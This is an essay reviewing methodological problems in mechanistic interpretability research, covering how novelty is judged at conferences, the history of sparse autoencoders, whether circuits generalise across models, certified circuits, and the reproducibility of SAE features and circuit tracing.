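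Some AI safety researchers have made the same complaint about their own community, particularly its vocabulary. Their colleagues study "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, while older papers discuss many of the same ideas under the name "entanglement". A newcomer who searches for one term may never find the work that uses the other.

The defence is that a new approach to an old problem can be productive. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, mechanistic researchers replied to their critics that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. The 2022 work on induction heads supports this reply, because it explained how pairs of attention heads interact, whereas earlier studies had described predictable heads one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went beyond what NLP researchers had done.

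### The ancestry of sparse autoencoders

SAEs are a good test of the charge because their central idea is decades old. In a 1996 study, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a method called sparse coding to represent small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few patterns from a larger set. They learned the patterns by balancing accuracy against sparsity in essentially the same way as Anthropic later did for Claude 3 Sonnet, but with pixels instead of activations.

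Olshausen and Field's most important result was about vision. The patterns they obtained were mostly short edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to. This suggested that the cells might respond to such edges because doing so is an efficient way to represent natural scenes.

NLP researchers later applied the idea to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. A word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so the vector for "tie" has to represent a piece of clothing, a drawn match and the act of tying a knot. In 2016, Arora and colleagues reported the new finding that such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of one vector for each meaning. They used sparse coding, an old method, to recover the meanings, which they described as lying in "superposition", the word interpretability researchers now use for overlapping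 features.

In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. Classical sparse coding searches for the best combination of patterns separately for each input. An autoencoder learns to compute the combination in one step, which makes very large datasets practical. To check the features, the researchers gave people a few words that strongly activated a feature, plus one that didn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. People did much better with the autoencoder's features than with the original vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this paper, among others, when they describe sparse encoding as a longstanding interest in NLP.

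Word vectors are fixed, whereas the activations inside a transformer depend on the surrounding text. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to these context-dependent activations in BERT. Some of the directions they found distinguished between senses of a word, and others, in higher layers, followed patterns across a sentence or longer passage.

By 2023, researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on word vectors and found sparse directions inside a transformer. Two teams combined these approaches that year. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, and Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to small Pythia models. The method was a modest step, but the findings were newer. The features were easier to describe than individual neurons, and the teams could change a model's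 output by intervening on them. They also used sparse decomposition for a new purpose, to separate the overlapping concepts that seemed to make neurons hard to interpret.

The charge of rediscovery therefore mostly holds for the method, but most of the findings were new. The findings are also less secure than the method. Nobody doubts that the optimisation works, but some of the evidence that the features are meaningful came from automatic description scores, a kind of evidence that Heap and colleagues later called into question.

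### What conferences and journals ask of reviewers

The written reviewing rules for 2026 don't require new methods, although reviewers have a reputation for demanding them. ICML (2026) tells reviewers that originality need not mean a new method and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines are almost identical on this point. However, ICML also gives "well-known results" as an example of a reason for strong rejection, and its main review form doesn't mention replications or negative results.

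NeurIPS lets authors submit negative results to its main track as one of five types of contribution. Authors must analyse the failure in depth, not just report that an experiment didn't work. The result must also matter to the field and contradict a widely held belief, but authors don't have to offer a remedy.

Requiring negative results to be surprising keeps out trivial failures, but it also favours the first team to report that a popular method doesn't work. A second team's confirmation may no longer surprise anyone, even though it is what would justify abandoning the method. Researchers can publish elsewhere, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when it reported its negative results on SAEs in a forum post.

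The main-track guidelines at NeurIPS don't mention replications either. For its separate track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) lists a category for reproducing, auditing and stress-testing evaluations, which would suit re-examining a benchmark better than repeating an experiment on a model's internals. The same track has a useful rule that reviewers who say a paper lacks novelty should give references, which discourages lazy objections.

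The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) comes closest to taking novelty out of the decision. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, acceptance depends on whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper that meets both conditions should be accepted even if its contribution is modest. Under the *Acceptance Criteria*, evidence matters most, and authors whose evidence falls short of their claims can reduce the claims instead of running more experiments. TMLR does reject papers that falsely claim to be new or that "merely re-implement an idea that has already been reproduced before".

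Suppose a team looks for a Golden Gate Bridge feature in a different language model, finds one that behaves as Anthropic described, and writes a paper about it. Under TMLR's rules, the paper is acceptable if the evidence is sound, some readers would be interested, and the team has done more than repeat an existing reproduction. At ICML or NeurIPS, the team would have to persuade reviewers that the result gives new insight, perhaps because it shows how far the original finding generalises. If the team doesn't find the feature, the paper could count as a negative result at NeurIPS, provided that people had expected the model to have the feature and the team can explain its absence.

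Researchers can publish in TMLR, whose review doesn't require much novelty, and still present the work at NeurIPS. The conference's journal track has 88 papers this year, 64 of them from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026), although the figures don't show how many of the 64 are replications.

### Why new ideas need some protection

Novelty should still count for something. Interpretability has few established facts, and a field that only tested its existing claims would be limited to what its first researchers happened to notice. Somebody had to look at pairs of attention heads before anyone could check whether induction heads exist in other models. The first study of a phenomenon also can't meet every standard, because the best controls often become clear only after others have proposed different explanations for the result.

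NeurIPS has a contribution type called Concept & Feasibility for ideas too large to validate in one paper. Its example is capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition whose inventors tested it mainly on variations of a dataset of handwritten digits. They didn't try to explore everything the design could do, but argued that the early results justified more work. Capsule networks never became a standard architecture, but publishing the idea let other people test it. Reviewers still have to check that the evidence in a Concept & Feasibility paper strongly supports its claims. An interpretability researcher who finds one striking feature in one model could meet that standard by claiming that such features can occur and leaving open how common they are.

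Reviewers learn more by asking which beliefs a paper should change, and whose, than by asking whether it is new. The SAE papers of 2023 gave NLP researchers who knew the earlier work little reason to think better of sparse decomposition as a technique, but good reason to think it could work on models that generate text. The papers also showed engineers a candidate tool for detecting faults in a model, but engineers would need to see it compared with simpler tools before switching to it.

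The same question shows why a replication can be worth publishing. Suppose that a reader thinks a finding is 50% likely to be true, and that a replication would succeed 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. After a success, the reader should raise the estimate to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

After a failed replication, the reader's confidence in the finding should fall to about 13%. A reader who was already 95% sure would rise only to about 98% after a successful one. A reviewer who rejects a successful replication because it contains nothing new assumes that most readers were already that sure.

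## Do findings hold beyond the cases studied?

Successfully replicating a finding about one model increases confidence in it but gives little information about other models. Interpretability researchers seldom check whether their findings hold in other models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit studies cover a single model, often at a single checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights from one point in training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, they typically don't know whether the larger GPT-2 Medium has it too, or whether it would appear again if someone retrained GPT-2 Small from a different random seed.

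A claim can hold over several different ranges. Take the claim that certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small carry out indirect object identification, the task of continuing "Ben gave the keys to" with "Anna". It might also hold for:

- other prompts for the same task, such as a paraphrase of the sentence
- other tasks, if the same heads help whenever the model has to pick one item out of several
- other training seeds, meaning networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights
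- other sizes, such as GPT-2 Medium
- other model families, such as Pythia or Google's Gemma, whose developers chose different designs and training data

A finding that generalises in one way may not generalise in another. For example, a mechanism could exist in every model family and still stop working in all of them when someone rephrases the prompt. Researchers also tend to forget to check whether findings hold across languages. Biderman and colleagues point out that most research in natural language processing uses models trained mainly on English but makes claims about "language models" in general.

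### When do two models have the same mechanism?

Attention heads are identified by their layer and their number within that layer. The number is arbitrary, so even if two models are trained identically except for the random seed, there is no reason to expect the same numbered head to do the same job in both. Researchers who find a circuit in one model and want to look for it in another must first decide what would count as the same circuit.

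Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows an answer from neurophysiology. Two animals never have identical brains, but neuroscientists still compare their nerve cells by function, timing, connections and gene activity. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing parts of neural networks:

- functional: the parts do the same job, wherever they are
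- positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training
- relational: they interact with other parts in the same way, as an induction head does with an earlier head that attends to the previous token
- configurational: they correspond to similar geometric arrangements of weights or activations

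Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary. The other axes describe what else might carry over, and a match on several of them makes it less likely that two circuits resemble each other by coincidence. The axes also make disagreements easier to settle. For example, a team that finds a known circuit in an unexpected layer has confirmed a claim about function and refuted one about position.

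Trott also suggests which mechanisms are likely to recur, using induction heads as his example. Their function is defined by tokens rather than by a concept people chose in advance. It is also obviously useful in training, because text often repeats itself and the model has to predict what comes next. The same function can extend to more abstract patterns, and some induction heads may match tokens of the same kind as well as exact repeats. This could help the model learn from examples in its prompt, although researchers dispute how much induction heads contribute to that.

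By these criteria, a head that attends to the previous token is a strong candidate to recur in other models. A Golden Gate Bridge feature is a weaker candidate because it represents a human concept and its usefulness depends on how often the training text mentions the bridge. But Trott drew the criteria from a mechanism already found in many models. They would be more convincing if they correctly predicted something nobody had looked for yet.

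### One kind of attention head in 36 models

To try out the axes, Trott studied heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one, which he calls 1-back heads. He used Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size. At each of 16 checkpoints, most of them early in training, he ran the models on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head he calculated

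R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i,i−1) is the share of its attention that the head gives to the previous token when it processes token i. A head that only ever looks one token back scores 1. To follow each model's development, Trott tracked the score of its strongest head.

The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of roughly 300 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their strongest heads reached higher scores. The heads' positions were much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and positions varied even more across model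 sizes.

This is good evidence for developmental correspondence. The earliest checkpoints also serve as a null model, because the same measurement on the same architecture showed little sign of such heads before training had taken effect. The evidence for functional correspondence is weaker, because Trott measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them to see whether the models' predictions depend on them, a limitation he acknowledges. He also reports an average correlation of 0.95 between the training curves of models of different sizes, but any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly.

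### How much can a few models show?

A simple calculation gives a sense of how far 36 models, or one, can support a general claim. Suppose a team draws n models at random from some population and finds the same mechanism in every one. If a share p of the population has the mechanism, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the smallest share that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives

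p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested, all with the mechanism | 95% lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 36 | 92% |
| 59 | 95% |

After a success in one model, 95% of the population of models could still lack the mechanism. After five successes in five models, it is fairly safe to claim only that a majority have it. If nine out of ten tested models have the mechanism, the lower bound on the share of the population that has it is about 61%, compared with 74% for ten out of ten.

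The calculation also depends on which population the claim is about. For other seeds of Pythia at the same four sizes, Trott has 36 models and a bound of about 92%. For model families, he has a sample of one, so the bound is 5%, and testing another hundred seeds of Pythia would not raise it.

The figures in the table are closer to a best case, because they assume random sampling, which nobody in the field does. Researchers choose models that have public weights, fit on their hardware and come with convenient tools. Trott ran his experiment on a laptop, which rules out most models that people use. He adds that the available models are a poor sample of possible ones, because their developers built them for particular commercial or research purposes. Developers also copy each other's designs and train on much of the same web text, so five popular models may provide less evidence than five independent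 ones would. Publication can distort the sample further if a team finds a circuit in one model but not in another and writes up only the success.

On the other hand, the formula ignores everything except the number of successes. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of copper doesn't need to test another 58, because there are good reasons to expect them to melt at the same temperature. Trott's criteria are meant to supply similar reasons for mechanisms. Almost any model that predicts text will benefit from knowing the previous token, so it is reasonable to expect 1-back heads outside the Pythia family. Nobody has an equally good argument that every model must represent honesty along one direction, so the number and variety of models tested matter more for a claim like that.

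### Stating what is supposed to transfer

Counting the models in which a finding holds only helps if it is clear what those models are supposed to have in common. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many findings fail to generalise because the evidence bears on a different question from the one in the claim. They want researchers to specify the exact quantity that would answer the question (the estimand), the set of changes to the model that the claim is about (the intervention class), and the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart (the equivalence class).

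One of their examples is refusal, a language model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. Suppose a researcher adds a direction v, with strength α, to the activations h at one layer. The intervention is that addition, with the rest of the computation left to run as usual. The estimand is the change in how often the model refuses:

effect = P(refusal | do(h := h + αv)) − P(refusal)

where "do" means that the researcher made the change, as opposed to merely observing activations that happened to have that value. Both probabilities are averages over a particular set of prompts.

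If the effect is large, the researcher can conclude that this intervention increases refusal on prompts like those tested. Joshi and colleagues stress that the result would not show that v is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the point about mechanisms. It reports that different kinds of refusal have geometrically different directions, yet steering along any of them makes the model refuse more, even when the request is harmless.

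For transfer to new settings, Joshi and colleagues point to the theory of transportability, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed to decide when a causal result from one population applies to another. They leave it as an open question how to use the theory for editing language models. Its simplest formula still shows what a researcher would have to assume. Divide the prompts into kinds, such as plain requests and role-play. Then

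effect in the new setting = Σ (effect on each kind) × (share of that kind in the new setting)

Suppose adding a steering vector v raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points on plain harmful requests and by 10 points on harmful requests hidden in role-play. On a test set with 90% plain requests, the average effect is 55 points. If real users send the two kinds equally often, the average falls to 35 points, even though the effect on each kind is unchanged.

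This works only if the effect on each kind of prompt is the same in both settings, the tests covered every kind that will occur, and the researcher knows the new proportions. Jailbreaks break the second condition because people keep inventing kinds that nobody has tested. Transfer to another model is harder still. The researcher must first find a counterpart to v in the new model, and can't assume that its effect is the same there, because that is the open question.

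The equivalence class helps explain why a finding can look secure and then fail. In Lee and colleagues' translation example, "the neuron responds to doctors" and "the neuron responds to men" belong to the same class until the data include a female doctor or a man with another job. To address this, Joshi and colleagues favour collecting data in which the concepts vary separately. With such data, some methods are mathematically guaranteed to recover the concepts, apart from their order and scale, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether the model uses them.

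A pragmatic researcher might object that a method needs no such theory if it works on a well-chosen test task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the test task matters only if it carries over to the real one, so the question of generalisation remains. Steering vectors and probes, for example, can become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Joshi and colleagues accept that testing on many kinds of input partly addresses this problem, and they have not yet shown that their framework can predict failures in advance.

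They also tried to measure how often the wording of claims goes further than the evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, 47% to 54% of the claims used wording that could suggest more than the method had established, depending on how the study treated conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The study used language models for most of the classification and counted "may encode" as "encodes". It therefore gives stronger evidence that a hurried reader could come away with too strong a conclusion than that researchers have misjudged their own results.

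### Mechanisms that carried over

Some findings have held up well in wider tests. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues reported that a GPT-2 model reuses much of its circuit for indirect object identification in a seemingly different task, which asks for the colour of an object in a list. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of various sizes. The circuits developed similarly at every size, and their high-level mechanisms stayed consistent, but the parts of the model that carried them out kept changing.

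Later work has mostly fitted this pattern. Trott's 1-back heads appeared at consistent times in training but in varying places. In an earlier study, he and his co-authors found that the heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses were in different layers across seeds. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description, because it records a detail of one network rather than a stable fact. A claim about the steps of a computation is more likely to hold in a second model.

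Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which models with different internal mechanisms behave differently in unusual cases. One of these studies trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models handled unfamiliar inputs. Two models with the same score on a standard test can therefore need different explanations, and the difference between them will show on inputs the test left out.

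A model's circuit can also vary within a single task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) examined how the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 adds two numbers. He divided the problems into 64 subtasks according to how many digits each number had, from one to eight. For each subtask, he ranked the model's roughly 79,000 connections by how much worse the model performed without each one. He compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

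Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, which produced about five groups. Problems with a longer first number tended to fall into a different group from those with a longer second number. Someone who understands addition knows that the order doesn't matter, but this grouping suggests that the model treats the two orders as different problems. Reversing the lengths also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, which supports this interpretation.

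Whether this counts as one addition circuit or five depends on the threshold Sun uses to group subtasks. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks fall into one group, which suggests a common core of parts. Close to 1, each subtask forms its own group. A researcher who studied only three-digit sums and another who studied sums of unequal length could therefore truthfully report different circuits for addition. Sun's own result also needs caution, because his addition experiment covers only one model.

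Induction heads remain the best-supported example of a mechanism that generalises. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and with similar development during training. The account of what the heads contribute to a model's abilities has generalised less well. The original work linked the heads' appearance to an improvement in learning from examples in the prompt. Biderman and colleagues describe later results that complicate this link, including evidence that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights.

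### Meanings that change with the dataset

The label that researchers give a neuron depends on which texts they search for its strongest activations. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT could seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and something else in another. The same was true of directions that combine many neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the narrowness of ordinary datasets. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron responds to a complicated mixture of properties. In a collection of news reports, the highest-scoring sentences might all be about court cases, because those contain the most of that mixture. In a collection of novels, they might all be about arguments between relatives. Someone who searched only one collection could easily conclude that the neuron responds to that one topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues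 recommended checking any interpretation on several datasets, which takes little extra work because the model needs no retraining.

Findings from SAEs also depend on the data used to train the SAEs. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small Qwen chat model, tested how well SAEs capture a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. SAEs trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. Their most relevant feature was coarse and steered the model less well than the direction itself. SAEs trained on chat data did better at both reconstruction and steering. A plausible reason is that web text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request.

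A feature's absence from an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. The absence can result from the SAE's random seed as well as its training text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs for Llama 3 differing only in their seed shared just 30% of their features. A feature that an SAE does find may detect the concept only in the kind of text where researchers identified it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that Gemma 2 features for whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently to other sets of questions.

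Circuits also depend on the data used to find them. To find one automatically, a researcher supplies examples that represent a task or concept. In separate work from 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested a common method for finding circuits in language models and found that the circuits changed markedly when they paraphrased the prompts. Paraphrasing a prompt doesn't change the task, so at least part of each circuit must have reflected the particular wording.

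### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a way to remove the parts of a circuit that depend on the choice of examples. They start with any method that turns a set of examples into a circuit, and then:

1. delete each example from the set at random, with a probability of 60% in their standard setting for images
2. run the method on the examples that are left
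3. repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions
4. keep a part of the network if the method almost always chooses it, reject it if the method almost never does, and otherwise mark it as undecided

"Almost always" means in more than 95% of runs in the standard setting, with an allowance for sampling error. The final circuit excludes undecided parts.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about the deletions. Suppose someone replaces one example in the original set. In 60% of runs, the procedure would have deleted that example anyway, so the replacement can't affect them. At worst, it changes the result in the other 40%. A part that the method chose in 95% of runs would still be chosen in at least 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected (0.6 × 0.6), so the same part could fall to 31% and lose its majority. In general, the guarantee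 covers r changes, where r is the whole-number part of

log(1.5 − τ) / log(p)

with τ for the required share of runs and p for the probability of deletion. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1. The changes can be additions, removals or replacements, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues say their result guarantees that the decision about each certified part will not change, but the argument above supports a slightly weaker claim. A part that drops from 95% to 55% keeps its majority but no longer meets the 95% requirement, so a fresh run on the altered examples could mark it as undecided.

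A guarantee against one change also covers much less than a full paraphrase of the dataset would require. Anani and colleagues report a guarantee that covers 59 changes. By their formula, this requires deleting nearly 99% of the examples in every run, so it is practical only when the original set is large.

In experiments by Anani and colleagues, the certified circuits also performed well in cases the formal guarantee doesn't cover. For GPT-2 Small, they matched the ordinary method's perfect accuracy on indirect object identification with 58% fewer connections. On a harder version of the task with unfamiliar prompts, they reached 91%, against 85% for ordinary circuits. When the researchers searched for circuits again on different kinds of images, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary ones did. In one image classifier, the parts that certification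 removed from a circuit for digital watches tended to respond to things often seen with watches, such as hands and wrists.

The most striking result comes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, where the certified circuits were 94% accurate, ordinary circuits 60% and the full classifier only 7%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. And if the full classifier usually fails on these photographs, a circuit that usually succeeds does not faithfully describe how the classifier processes them. The circuit may have isolated useful evidence that the rest of the network overrides, which would be an interesting but different finding.

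The guarantee covers whether a circuit is stable, not whether it is correct. If every photograph of a crocodile includes a river, parts that respond to rivers can pass certification, because deleting photographs will not expose them. A method that ignored the examples and always returned the same circuit would pass every time. The guarantee also applies only to the given model and circuit-finding method, so it does not show whether another ablation method would pick different parts, or whether another model has the same circuit. A circuit that fails certification probably depends partly on the choice of examples, while one that passes still needs tests of faithfulness and of transfer to other models.

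### Is a narrow claim good enough?

All these difficulties arise for claims that reach beyond the evidence, so a researcher could avoid them by claiming less. If a paper reports that certain heads perform a task in GPT-2 Small on sentences of a certain form, what happens in Gemma doesn't affect whether that claim is true. Trott distinguishes research that aims at general laws from research that describes an individual case, and grants that generalisation is no concern for the second kind. Describing one case can be valuable in itself. A company that wants to know why its own chatbot gives dangerous advice needs facts about that chatbot, whether or not they are true of any other.

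This defence works better for other models than for other prompts. Even a claim about one model makes predictions about new inputs, because an explanation that covers only the outputs the researcher has already seen is of little use. Researchers therefore have to state the scope specifically enough for someone else to check. Readers can work out which prompts should work from "sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names", but not from "similar inputs". Researchers also need to fix the scope before the final test, or they can exclude the failures and report a perfect result on the rest.

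Even a correct narrow claim may not stay useful for long. Trott quotes a 2020 article in which Chris Olah and colleagues considered what would happen if most mechanisms did not recur across models. Researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Models have kept changing, so a detailed account of one can be out of date before anyone has used it.

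Automation might solve this problem. If software could find the circuits in each new model with little effort, researchers would have less need to extrapolate from old ones. Trott replies that they would still need a theory to make sense of the results and to describe how models differ. The software itself would also have to generalise. A method validated on GPT-2 Small might give wrong answers on a much larger model, where checking them is harder.

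The best narrow claims make it easy for others to find their limits. Trott's main result could be stated as the claim that in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the strongest 1-back head emerges after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. Another researcher could test that with a tenth seed. Someone with more computing power could repeat the measurement on OLMo 2, another openly released family that Trott suggests for such work, bringing the number of model families tested to two.

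## Can other researchers reproduce the results?

Anyone with modest computing power can check Trott's claim about Pythia, because the developers released the models' weights and copies saved throughout training. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is much harder to check, because it belongs to a model whose internals outsiders can't access. Reproducibility depends on what the original team released and on whether the method gives the same answer when run again.

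### What a repeat needs

To repeat a typical study of a model's internals, another team needs:

- the model's weights, in the exact version that the original team used
- the code, with its settings and random seeds
- the trained SAE or probe, because a retrained one may differ
- the prompts or texts that the team ran through the model
- the rule for choosing which examples, features or attention heads to analyse and report
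- the judgement by which the team named a feature, such as the instructions it gave to a labelling model

Researchers can easily leave out their selection rules and how they decided on names, because these decisions aren't stored in files. A feature's label depends on which texts a researcher reads, so if two teams name the same feature differently, they can't tell why unless both state how they chose their texts.

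A result can depend on the random seed, even when the seed seems unimportant. One team found good matches between SAE features in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that Google DeepMind told them every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. They think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

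### When the model is closed

A laboratory that publishes on a closed model keeps the weights private, and often the trained SAE too. Outsiders can send the model a prompt and read the reply, but they can't read its activations. During the 24 hours that *Golden Gate Claude* was available, for example, the public could confirm that the steered model talked about the bridge, but nobody outside Anthropic could check whether a new text activated the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The claim about what the feature represents therefore rests on Anthropic's own measurements. Releasing the SAE alone would not have changed this, because an SAE takes the model's activations as input.

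A laboratory that withholds a model's weights can still release its code, its prompts, every rating behind an average score, and the texts that activate each of a random sample of features most and least strongly. Outsiders could then relabel the features, recompute the averages and check the analysis for mistakes. They would still have to trust that the activations are genuine and that the laboratory ran the experiments as described.

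Researchers can also try the method on an open-weight model. If it works, the published description was complete enough to follow, and the method doesn't depend on something peculiar to the laboratory's systems. But success can't confirm that a particular circuit exists in the closed model, because mechanisms can differ between models. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the laboratory can reply that the open model was too small.

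### Goodfire's repeat of circuit tracing

Anthropic published the circuit tracing method in 2025 and applied it to its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, on a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons that alternate with its attention heads. The transcoder takes the input to the MLP at each layer and uses sparse features to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature influenced the others, and the model's next token, on one prompt.

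In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a team at the interpretability company Goodfire tried circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small. The team trained its own transcoder, with 589,824 features, and wrote its own code to build the graphs, using Anthropic's open-source software only to display them. The transcoder's basic quality scores were consistent with those Anthropic had reported.

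The test prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. They found that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it, which gave Goodfire a partial answer to compare with. Goodfire picked the features with the greatest influence on the most likely completions, then measured how each feature affected every possible end year for every possible starting year.

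Some of the results matched those of Hanna and colleagues' 2023 study. Several of the most influential features became active just before larger numbers in a sequence and promoted later years, much as the neurons in that study do. One even responded to a date in Roman numerals. Using the transcoder, the researchers also found these features without the earlier study's laborious interventions.

Other results didn't match. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" strongly promoted years above about 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 after a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised special case than a comparison of numbers. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The team also found a feature with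 no clear counterpart in the 2023 account. It promoted even numbers after odd ones and became active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire reasonably concludes that the results validate the method's ability to find interesting structure, but the results are weaker evidence that the method finds the right circuit. The team selected its features using a single prompt, then hand-picked the clearest or most interesting ones to present. For many features, the texts that activated them suggested a different role from their measured effects, and the team couldn't identify why. It suspects that its way of measuring effects, designed for ordinary transformers, may not suit transcoders. The team also didn't decide in advance how close a match would count as success. The exercise was a replication of the 2023 account by a different method and a test of Anthropic's method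 on a new model, but it gives no direct evidence about any circuit in Claude.

### The same model, different features

A team with every file it needs can still get a different result when it retrains an SAE. To measure how different, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on one MLP of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

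SAE features, like attention heads, have arbitrary numbers, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They measured the similarity of two directions a and b by their cosine,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, then gave every feature in one SAE a different partner in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. An SAE has two directions for each feature, one to detect it and one to add back when rewriting the activations, so they did the matching once for each. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This still allows an angle of about 46 degrees. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so 0.7 is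 far above chance.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The lower figure of 30% came from larger SAEs, with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one SAE. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

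The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger SAEs. SAEs with a penalty on total feature activity, like the one Anthropic used, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. The bridge feature's stability is therefore hard to guess, since Anthropic used the more stable kind of SAE but gave its largest one 34 million features.

Features that don't reappear can still be easy to describe. One of the Pythia SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

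Good overall performance doesn't guarantee stable features in an SAE either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2, even 5 million tokens gave reconstruction close to the reference's. But for one TopK-style design, only 2% of features matched the reference by the same 0.7 rule after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

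The true overlap between independent runs may be lower still. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random weights.

### Can different features describe the same thing?

The best reply in defence of SAEs is that two different sets of features can describe the same activations equally well. Similarly, two maps of a town can have grids that point in different directions. Each building then has different coordinates on the two maps, but the distances between buildings are the same.

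*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* offers evidence for this. In its main experiment, the paper trained 96 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Many features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The higher average is consistent with the 30% for Llama 3, because smaller SAEs tend to overlap more.

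The unstable features also mattered less. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Using four times as many roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable features are active. Unstable features were often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

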